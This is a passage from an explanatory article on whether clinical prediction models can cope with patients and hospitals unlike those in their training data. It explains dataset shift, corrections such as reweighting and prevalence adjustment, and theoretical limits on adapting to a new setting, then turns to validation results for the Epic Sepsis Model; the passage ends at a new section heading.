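# Can clinical prediction models adapt to new data, or do they only repeat their training data?

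## What does it mean to say that a clinical model only repeats its training data?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses what clinicians have recorded about a patient to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or a future event, such as death after surgery or a relapse of multiple sclerosis. Some models are regression equations with a handful of terms, and others are neural networks with millions of parameters. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that found 263 models in obstetrics alone and another that found 606 related to covid-19. Hospitals run some models in the background of the electronic health record, which alerts a doctor or nurse when a patient's predicted risk passes a set level.

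Clinicians who doubt these models often argue that a model learns from past patients, so it can only give back what their records contained. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Science*, a medical student's essay from 2020, bluntly claims that AI cannot read or interpret new cases because its data come from patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated. A more careful version comes from Singapore. For *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 doctors about an imaginary system that recommends antibiotics and was trained on one hospital's former inpatients. In the scenario, a 65-year-old tourist from South India develops a fever two days after bowel surgery, and her bacteria may differ from the local ones. A junior doctor in a surgical specialty said that the system could not learn from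 "a completely new and sudden dataset", and called this the difference between AI and a physician.

Academic reviews make similar arguments. In *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will not replace physicians within five to ten years, partly because it performs poorly outside its training distribution (the mix of patients, measurements and outcomes behind a model's training records). In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) object even for ordinary patients, arguing that a model's output is an average over the training population and not a diagnosis tailored to the individual. Testing these claims requires knowing what a model keeps from its training records and what it does with a new patient.

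### From past records to an alert

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a convenient example because its math is simple and hundreds of American hospitals have used it. Sepsis is a whole-body reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic has since released an updated version, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) examined in 227,091 hospital stays.

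The developers needed predictors from each record, meaning facts available before anyone knows how the stay will end. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. Predictors may also describe what the staff do. Sepsis Watch, a model at Duke University, uses whether clinicians have given antibiotics or measured lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that such inputs improved the model's performance. Such a model learns something about a hospital's practices as well as its patients' physiology.

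The developers also needed to know whether each patient developed sepsis. Records that include this outcome are called labelled data, and the label depends on who defines sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who had tested the model objected that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

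The Epic model is a logistic regression, in which every predictor x has a weight b. The computer adds up s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Fitting the model means using the training data to choose the weights. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates a risk for every training patient and compares it with what happened. The usual measure of error is −ln(risk) for a patient who developed sepsis and −ln(1 − risk) for one who did not, so a predicted risk of 90% gives an error of 0.1 if sepsis follows and 2.3 if it does not. The computer then adjusts the weights to make the average error over all the training patients as small as it can. Epic used a penalised regression, which adds a penalty for large weights so that the model is less likely to fit chance patterns.

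Fitting minimises average error, so common kinds of patients influence the weights most. Fifty patients with an unusual condition make up about one part in 8,000 of Epic's training set, so the weights could be badly wrong for all fifty while barely raising the average error.

Training produces a list of weights, and the model doesn't use the training records after that. When a new patient arrives, the hospital's software puts her values into the formula and calculates a risk score. A score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert, though developers can add other conditions. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which was trained on five years of data from three hospitals, issues an alert only when there is a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted something they could verify at the bedside. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield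 and colleagues, 2022) reports 31,591 TREWS alerts in 469,419 screened encounters. If the weights stay fixed during use, the model is called a locked model, so entering the same values twice gives the same score.

### Why "repeats" cannot mean "memorises"

In an invented example, b₀ is −4, and fever adds 0.9 to the sum, raised lactate 1.2 and recent chemotherapy 0.8. A patient with none of the three has a risk of 1.8%, and a patient with all three has a risk of 25%. The calculation is the same whether the training records held a thousand patients with that combination or none. Most of the possible combinations in a real model don't appear in its training records. Twenty yes-or-no predictors can combine in 1,048,576 ways, more than twice the number of encounters from which Epic built its model.

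The medical student's version of the claim is therefore false. Every clinical prediction model estimates risks for patients outside its training data, and developers judge it by how accurate those estimates are. Models do sometimes memorise their training data, but this is a fault, which statisticians call overfitting. Efthimiou and colleagues describe its extreme form, a model with no error on its training patients and large errors on new ones. Developers use standard checks to detect overfitting. In tenfold cross-validation, for instance, they divide the records into ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

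The claim is more defensible if it is about the relationship between predictors and outcome, which the model does carry over unchanged. The 25% in the invented example is right only if the three contributions add up in such patients as the formula assumes, and if fever and lactate mean the same at the new hospital as they did at the old ones. Even a relationship that fits the data well can mislead. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a model that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the training records, because doctors had sent them to intensive care. The model reproduced a real pattern, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

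A model can pass a test on held-out patients from the same hospitals and still have this problem. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) notes that a cardiology model can be biased by an unrepresentative training population even if it avoids overfitting. A mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called dataset shift. It can affect the mix of patients, the frequency of the outcome or the link between patient characteristics and the outcome.

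Toma and Yusupov's objection about averages is also too broad. The average covers only patients whom the formula does not distinguish from this one, a much smaller group than the whole training population. They themselves accept that models can produce patient-specific risks when the predictors are informative and the probabilities accurate. Their remaining point, that a probability gives no certainty about a single person, applies to probabilities from any source.

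### What the accuracy figures measure

Whether a model has coped with new patients depends on which measure one looks at. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) gives figures for one model at one threshold. The model flagged 82.4% of the encounters in which sepsis developed (its sensitivity) and 19.3% of those in which it did not (its false-positive rate), and 11.4% of the flagged encounters were true cases. Together the three percentages imply about 29 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients:

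| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 187 | 211 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 784 | 789 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome, here 24 out of 211. Staff must assess almost nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), sepsis occurred in 7% of 38,455 hospitalisations. With 70 cases per 1,000 instead of 29, and the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the positive predictive value in the table would rise to about 24% without any change in the model. The value also depends on how sepsis is defined, and under two other definitions the 2026 evaluation found values of 6.8% and 5.9%. For TREWS, which had a sensitivity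 of 82%, clinicians confirmed 38% of the evaluated alerts, but they were the same clinicians who received the alerts, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold. Pairing each of the 29 patients with sepsis with each of the 971 without it gives 28,159 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Sendak and colleagues point out that the AUROC does not reflect how common the outcome is and gives no practical guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert.

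The AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. If every risk a model produces were halved, the ranking of patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies is called calibration. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives the example of a group of patients with an average predicted probability of 0.4, of whom 40% should have the outcome. A model can therefore rank patients at a new hospital as well as it did before, while its probabilities are badly off. Researchers check both ranking and calibration through external validation, which tests the model on patients from a place or period not used to build it.

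### New settings, unusual patients and the word "adapt"

The Singapore doctor's answer confused two problems, because the question was about one woman with a fever and the answer was about a new dataset. A hospital that had treated several thousand visitors from South India, and knew which bacteria they carried and which antibiotics worked, would have labelled data from a new setting. It could measure how far the model's accuracy had fallen and repair the model with the methods Efthimiou and colleagues describe: shifting the baseline risk, re-estimating some of the weights or adding predictors.

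A hospital that began to receive such visitors last week has no labelled data for this new setting. Its staff can see that the patients differ from those in the training records, but they cannot yet tell whether the predictions are wrong. Some outcomes take a long time to label. For example, one-year survival can only be confirmed after a year.

The tourist is a single unusual patient, and her outcome will reveal little about the model because a predicted risk of 20% is compatible with either result. The training records may include almost nobody like her, and developers sometimes deliberately leave out a predictor that matters for unusual patients. Efthimiou and colleagues give the example of a rare mutation with a strong effect, which a developer may omit because too few patients carry it to estimate that effect reliably. The formula then gives a carrier the same risk as an otherwise identical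 patient without the mutation.

"Adapt" is also ambiguous. Most developers use it to mean that a model's parameters change. *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* (2025), which describes a model trained on data from a Danish online treatment service, acknowledges that such models apply only where conditions are statistically similar to those of training, and adds that retraining requires few enough resources for a regional service to do it with data from local patients. Developers call it fine-tuning when they train the existing model further on local data, and continual learning when they keep doing so as new outcomes arrive.

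Other models can use new information while their parameters stay fixed. In in-context learning, the user gives the model a set of labelled examples along with the new patient's data, and the prediction depends on both. Large language models and some models built for tabular data can do this. Such a model can be locked in the strict sense, with identical inputs giving identical outputs, because the new examples are part of the input.

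A clinician may instead mean that the model cannot recognise when a case does not fit. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist in Liège said in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026). This is true of a logistic regression on its own, which turns any set of numbers into a risk. Toma and Yusupov propose running a second program alongside the model to flag patients whose values are far from those in the training data. The flag does not improve the prediction, but it gives the clinician a reason to look again. Doctors do not always notice a poor fit themselves. Of the 30 doctors in Singapore, 14 saw the problem with the tourist only after the interviewer prompted them to think about where the system's data came from.

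Changing a model's parameters to fit a new setting, or giving it examples from that setting, requires patients with known outcomes, but flagging an unusual patient does not. The claim that a model only repeats its training data may therefore be true for a hospital in its first week with a new kind of patient and false there a year later, and the answer may be different again for the tourist.

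## What can be guaranteed about patients unlike those a model learned from?

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well rules learned from examples work on new examples, gives a guarantee for patients a model has never seen, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about where those patients come from. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), the theory assumes that one unknown distribution, which can have any shape, governs both which cases turn up and how their features relate to their labels, and that every training example is drawn independently from it. For the guarantee to apply to a clinical model, future patients must come from the same mix of people, measurements and outcomes as the training records.

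Fitting a model makes its average error small on the training patients, but developers want a small average error over the whole population. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain that nobody can calculate the population error without seeing every possible patient, so developers have to use the training error in its place.

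The gap between the two averages is easiest to bound when a finished model is tested on held-out patients. Hoeffding's inequality gives at least a 95% probability that the error rate on n test patients is within √(3.69 / (2n)) of the error rate in the whole population. With 10,000 test patients the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so a model that misclassifies 8% of them should misclassify between 6.6% and 9.4% of the population.

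Those people don't need to resemble any particular training patient. However, the guarantee doesn't cover any small group of patients, because the figure is an average. Nor does it hold if the distribution changes, however many records the developers have. Testing on ten million patients from the old hospital would shrink the margin to 0.04 points, but only for the error rate at that hospital. The standard guarantee therefore covers only reproducibility. Wan and colleagues point out that clinical researchers call a model reproducible if it stays accurate in a new sample from the same population, and transportable if it stays accurate in a different but related one.

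### How a new setting can differ

There are two ways to break down the probability of meeting a patient with characteristics X and outcome Y:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y∣X) = P(Y) × P(X∣Y)

P(Y∣X) is the risk of the outcome for patients with given characteristics, and P(X∣Y) is the distribution of characteristics among patients with a given outcome. Each of the main kinds of dataset shift changes one factor and leaves another unchanged. The examples in this table follow *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

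| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | A model trained on younger patients is used on older ones |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | A disease is rarer at the new hospital but causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(Y∣X) | P(X), in the pure case | A revised treatment protocol changes the outcomes of similar patients |

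Butler and colleagues add a fourth case, in which an outcome stays as common as before but looks different in the data, for example because another hospital's scanner produces different images of the same disease. They also warn that several factors usually change together in healthcare.

You can't always tell the cause of a shift, or its remedy, from the statistical pattern. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and try a standard correction for covariate shift, but it has little effect. They then find that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be recalibrated. A shift can also appear when nobody's health has changed. More sensitive diagnostic tools can move cancer patients from one disease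 stage to another, which changes the survival rate within each stage even though every patient lives as long as before.

These definitions assume that X is known, but a hospital record contains only what somebody decided to measure. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the characteristics that staff could observe from those they did observe. Clinical presence shift is a change in which tests staff perform (O) and how much time passes between observations (E). In symbols, P(O, E) changes while P(X) and P(Y∣X, O, E) stay the same. Suppose that doctors at one hospital measure lactate only when they suspect sepsis, and 30% of the patients they test have it. Another hospital measures lactate in everyone on arrival, and 3% have sepsis. A patient with a lactate result is then one tenth as likely to have sepsis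 at the second hospital, even if the two hospitals treat identical patients. In the recorded data, this difference looks like both covariate shift and concept shift.

A study by Jeanselme and colleagues gives no support to the idea that a model is safer to move to a new setting if it ignores when tests were done and which were missing. The study used 21 laboratory tests from the first day to predict survival in 31,692 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital. Staff test some weekend patients less than similar weekday patients, so the researchers trained some models on weekday admissions and others on weekend admissions, then tested both on weekend patients. They measured the gap between the two in the C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times. The average gap was 0.016 for a neural network that ignored the timing and absence of tests. It was 0.011 for a network that received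 this information as input, and also for one that learned to predict the next measurements along with survival. The standard deviations were 0.009 to 0.012, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

### What developers can repair without new outcomes

A hospital in its first week with a new kind of patient has their characteristics but not their outcomes. If the only problem is covariate shift, this can be enough. The usual method is importance weighting, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Each training patient receives a weight equal to the ratio of two probabilities:

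w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 80% of the training patients are under 65, but only 40% of the new hospital's patients are. Younger training patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older ones a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If a model misclassifies 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones, its error rate is 7% in the training population and 11% after weighting. The 11% is a correct forecast for the new hospital if the error rate within each age group stays the same. Developers can also refit the model with these weights, so that mistakes on older patients count for more.

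The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of patient at the new hospital must also appear in the training data. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure model trained only on men. Calculating the weight for women would require dividing by zero, and reweighting men's records cannot supply data on women. Even with overlap, weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted patients dominate it. In the age example, 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones.

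Weighting is also unnecessary when the model is flexible enough to have learned the right risk for every kind of patient, because covariate shift does not change that risk. Dockès and colleagues showed this with UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 participants with a different age distribution. Weighting helped a simple linear model, which could fit only part of the age range well, but slightly worsened gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees. The flexible model did better than the linear one with or without the shift, contrary to a common belief that simple models are safer in new populations.

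Hospitals may not have the data the method requires. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points out that developers often build a model at one institution with no access to patient-level data from the places that will use it. The training data may also be missing some patients' outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines a model trained on patients from one hospital in eICU, a database of intensive care stays. A patient's outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. Correcting only for the differences between patients, or only for the missing outcomes, can give a wrong estimate of how well the model will work at another hospital.

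Label shift has a simpler repair, which uses Bayes' rule and leaves the model itself alone. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of a disease, and 10% of the training population had it. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

- Before anyone looks at the patient's characteristics, the odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.
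- The model's prediction corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429, so the characteristics multiply the odds by 0.429/0.111 = 3.86.
- At a hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204.
- The corrected odds are 0.0204 × 3.86 = 0.0787, which is a risk of 0.0787/1.0787, or about 7.3%.

The multiplier of 3.86 still applies because patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it. In a logistic regression, the whole correction is to subtract 1.69 from the constant term, b₀. This doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same, but a doctor who read the uncorrected 30% would overestimate this patient's risk fourfold.

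The hospital doesn't need to know its new prevalence, because it can estimate it with a method called expectation-maximisation. The method starts with a guess, corrects every new patient's predicted risk as above, and uses the average corrected risk as the next guess, repeating until the figure settles. It can fail if the meaning of the labels has changed too. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a tumour category that did not exist under the new hospital group's annotation standard. The procedures it tested for estimating prevalence and detecting a mismatch did not reveal this from the data, so someone had to find it in the documentation. Lower prevalence may also come with milder disease. Butler and colleagues note that patients in primary care tend to be earlier in their illness than patients in hospital. If the disease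 is milder, P(X∣Y) changes and the multiplier of 3.86 is no longer right.

Concept shift is harder to correct. Suppose a hospital introduces a treatment that halves mortality from a disease, and its staff begin it after the model has made its prediction at admission. A patient with a predicted 20% risk of death now has a 10% risk. The hospital admits the same patients as before, so every importance weight is 1. The model's average prediction is also unchanged, so expectation-maximisation estimates no change in mortality. Both corrections therefore leave the prediction at 20%. A neighbouring hospital without the treatment would have identical admission records and need no correction, so no analysis of those records alone can show which hospital needs one.

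Patients' outcomes would soon show that the predictions are too high. If the model predicts 20 deaths among the first 100 patients and about 10 occur, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Staff can correct the predictions even earlier if they know what caused the change. If a good randomised trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk of death for all kinds of patients, and everyone at the hospital receives it, staff can halve the predictions on the first day. The trial provides outcomes from patients elsewhere and a reason to expect the same effect at this hospital.

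### A bound on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what anyone can promise about a new population without assuming a particular kind of shift. They call the training population the source and the new one the target, and they prove that for every model h in a chosen family of models

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

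Error here means the share of patients the model misclassifies. An ordinary validation study measures source error, which is the error at the original hospital.

The divergence measures how much the two populations' characteristics differ in ways that matter to this family of models. Two models in the family may disagree with each other more often in one population than in the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs. Developers can approximate it without any outcomes by training a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. If the best classifier can only guess, the divergence is 0. If it separates the groups perfectly, the divergence is 2 and the bound is useless. If it misclassifies 40% of the patients in each group, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4. Strictly, the classifier must sort patients by whether some pair of models in the family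 disagrees about them. When developers estimate the divergence from a sample, the bound also has an extra term that shrinks as the sample grows.

The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, meaning the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one model in the family achieves. With a source error of 8%, a divergence of 0.4 and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 8 + 20 + 3 = 31%.

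The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target patients on whom the two models disagree. By the definition of divergence, that share exceeds the share of source patients on whom they disagree by at most half the divergence. The source share is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. Combining these bounds shows that the target error of h is at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

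Nobody can calculate λ without outcomes from the new population, because it includes the error on that population. Concept shift enters the bound through λ. Suppose that two hospitals have identical patients, so the divergence is 0, but one patient in ten has a type of disease that is fatal at the first hospital and curable at the second. Any model that predicts correctly for those patients at one hospital is wrong about them at the other, so λ is at least 10%. Nobody could detect this from the new hospital's unlabelled records.

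The bound is a worst case, and a model may do much better. It is also of little use for judging how well a model predicts rare outcomes. If 3% of patients develop sepsis at both hospitals, a model that never predicts sepsis has an error rate of 3% at each, so a model with a low bound on its error rate can still be clinically useless.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, an algorithm cannot avoid the last two terms by studying the new patients' characteristics during training. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for success, but covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If one is missing, then for any algorithm that does not see the new patients' outcomes, there is a case where the remaining conditions hold and the algorithm has at least an even chance of misclassifying half or more of those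 patients.

The argument uses two situations that look identical to the algorithm but need opposite predictions. One of the paper's examples can be retold with a blood marker that runs from 0 to 1. In the training data, patients have the disease if the marker is below 0.7 or above 0.9, and are healthy in between. The model must use a single cutoff and call everyone below it diseased. Its best choice is 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of patients above 0.9. At the new hospital, all patients are above 0.9. Importance weighting keeps only the training patients in that range, who all have the disease, and so moves the cutoff to 1. The algorithm receives the same data whether the new patients are ill or healthy, but weighting reduces the error from 100% to 0 if they are ill and raises it from 0 to 100% if they are healthy.

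Covariate shift, the assumption that the same marker value carries the same risk in both groups, does not rule out the second possibility. The formal proof gives training patients and new patients slightly different values, alternating like odd and even numbers. No value occurs in both groups, so the assumption holds automatically and guarantees nothing. Real patients with dozens of laboratory results also almost never have exactly the same values. Developers therefore have to assume that similar patients have similar risks, and they have to decide what counts as similar.

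The theorem applies to every method of turning these data into predictions, so a physician with only the same data would do no better. The theorem doesn't mean that prediction in new settings usually fails, and the paper notes that people, animals and machines often adapt successfully. It concludes that researchers should look for other assumptions that capture what experts know about their field.

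Knowing the outcomes of some patients from the new setting removes much of the difficulty. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a model that minimises a weighted sum of its error on patients from the new setting, with weight α, and its error on the original patients, with weight 1 − α. The harm from the difference between the populations is at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ), which is zero when developers use only local outcomes (α = 1). But they then have fewer patients to learn from, so the best α depends on how many local outcomes they have and how different the populations are.

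### Predicting from relationships that should stay the same

Causal knowledge is one source of the extra assumptions. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) states that if some features have the same relationship with the outcome in every setting, a model that uses only those features will be reliable in new settings too. Causes of the outcome are good candidates for such features, because a change in how a hospital prescribes or records things doesn't change how a damaged artery affects the heart.

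Butler and colleagues apply this to predicting whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Their data include a blood marker of Alzheimer's disease and whether a doctor has prescribed donepezil, a drug for its symptoms. A prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia is near if the clinic reserves donepezil for advanced cases, but not if it prescribes the drug at the first symptoms. A developer who knows that clinics differ in this way can leave prescriptions out of the model before it fails.

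Some invented numbers show the cost. Suppose that half the patients at the first clinic take donepezil, and that 60% of them and 20% of the others develop severe dementia. At the second clinic the overall rate is also 40%, but prescriptions are unrelated to it. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded 1 or 0), is lower for better predictions:

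| Model | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the prescription (predicts 60% or 20%) | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Ignores it (predicts 40% for everyone) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The stable model performs worse than one that also uses unstable predictors in the setting where both were trained, but better in other settings. Butler and colleagues describe the performance of stable predictors as a lower bound on what a model can achieve after deployment. Unstable predictors may improve on that performance, but no one can verify this in advance.

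Removing everything that differs between settings can do far more harm. Age distributions, for example, often vary from one hospital to another. When Dockès and colleagues removed the effect of age from the data in the UK Biobank experiment, predictions became worse in every combination of training and test populations, because age was still informative about smoking even though it differed between the groups.

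The causal approach also depends on assumptions that data from one hospital cannot confirm. Modelers must know which relationships are stable, or infer this from several settings that differ in the relevant way. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. The stable predictors must also be in the record. Above all, the process that produces the outcome has to stay the same. The treatment that halves mortality changes that process directly, so a model built only on the true causes of death would be as wrong as any other until somebody added the treatment to it. Jeanselme and colleagues cite tests in which several methods designed for such shifts did not improve predictions across hospitals.

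Diagnosis adds a further complication because the model must predict a disease from the symptoms it causes. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) shows that for such problems, generally no single predictor is best in every setting, since prevalence can change. The patient whose risk falls from 30% to 7.3% is an example, because her symptoms have the same cause at both hospitals but the correct probability differs. The paper also shows that the extra error is at most proportional to the change in prevalence, so predictors based on stable features often remain useful.

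### Can models interpolate but not extrapolate?

Machine-learning models can sometimes extrapolate beyond the cases they have seen, and they can fail to interpolate between them. The common slogan that they can interpolate but not extrapolate is therefore wrong if taken literally.

A model can be wrong even when it interpolates between training patients. In the construction with alternating values, a model with no errors in training is wrong about almost every new patient, although nearly all of the new patients lie between two training patients. Concept shift also causes such errors in ordinary hospitals. After the new treatment arrives, a patient who is typical of the training data can have half the predicted risk.

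Clinical prediction models routinely extrapolate. In the geometric sense, a model extrapolates when a patient's data are not a weighted average of the data it was trained on. No combination of yes-or-no answers is a weighted average of other combinations, so a model extrapolates for a patient with fever, raised lactate and recent chemotherapy whenever nobody in the training records had that exact set of answers. A logistic regression can still predict her risk well if the predictors' effects really are additive.

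The claim that models only repeat their training data is closer to the truth when a single measurement falls outside the range in that data. Suppose that the training patients are between 40 and 70 years old, that the risk is 10% at 70, and that each year of age adds 0.05 to the sum that a logistic regression converts into a risk. For a patient of 85, the regression predicts 19%. Gradient boosting groups patients using cutoffs found in the training data. Because that data includes no one over 70, it gives the 85-year-old the same 10% as a 70-year-old. The two models can fit the training patients equally well. Their predictions for older patients differ because the models have different forms, and only outcomes in older patients, or knowledge of how the disease progresses with age, can show which is better.

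A patient's similarity to the training data is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to whether a prediction will be correct. The tourist with a fever described in the Singapore interviews might have an age, temperature and white cell count well within the range of the hospital's records. The system could still recommend the wrong antibiotic, because she differs from earlier patients in her bacteria's resistance, which may not be in her record at that point.

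## How well do clinical models work at hospitals where they were not built?

Researchers have tested both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model at hospitals that did not help build them, and the results range from no better than guessing to very good. Differences between hospitals explain part of that range. The rest comes from changes Epic made to the model and from which predictions researchers count.

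### Version 1 in Michigan and Houston

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, using admissions from 2018 and 2019. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6 on a scale from 0 to 100, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts might have helped the 183 patients with sepsis (7%) whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time.

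The gap between Epic's figures and 0.63 reflects a change in the definition of sepsis as well as the move to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, told the University of Michigan that Epic had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. His team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

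In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would produce fewer false positives. A higher threshold would also miss more cases and would not change the AUROC of 0.63.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within the next six hours and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. When the researchers counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, the figures rose to about 42% and 31%, but half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after it had begun. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers think differences from Epic's original population probably reduced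 the model's accuracy. However, they do not report accuracy separately for each group, and Epic had again defined sepsis differently, so the results do not show which of these explains the low accuracy.

### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022 Epic replaced the logistic regression with a gradient-boosted tree model and allowed hospitals to fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

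*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed version 2 at four health systems from the day each began to use it. The researchers set a separate alert threshold for each system so that alerts would catch 60% of the patients with sepsis.

| Health system | Kind of hospital | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
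| University of Michigan | Academic referral centre | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Academic referral centre | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | Six academic and community hospitals | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Safety-net hospital | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

An alert could perform very differently at a hospital that copied its threshold from another hospital. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases. At Emory, a threshold of 14 would catch more than 60% but produce many more false alarms.

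MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. But sepsis was so much rarer there that a flagged patient was less likely to have it than a flagged patient in Oregon.

The researchers suggest that AUROC varied partly because the hospitals' patients differed. At Emory and MetroHealth, 60% to 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% to 44% at the two referral centres. Sepsis that begins later, in people already in hospital with something else, is more complicated and harder to predict. Laboratory routines also differed. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The AUROCs do not cover these patients, for whom the model had no usable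 score.

Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. All four health systems had fine-tuned version 2 but ran version 1 as Epic had built it. Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the improvement, because Epic had also changed the algorithm and tried to correct earlier problems with the model's design. No site ran version 2 without fine-tuning, and the researchers say they cannot judge how it would have performed.

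The comparison also calls for caution because staff saw version 2's alerts. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that led a doctor to order both could help create the outcome it predicted. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after version 2 arrived, so this effect was probably small.

Version 1's fixed formula ranked patients fairly well at one health system and poorly at another, in the same study and with the same definition of sepsis. So hospitals differ in ways that affect how well a locked model works.

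### One score per patient, or every score

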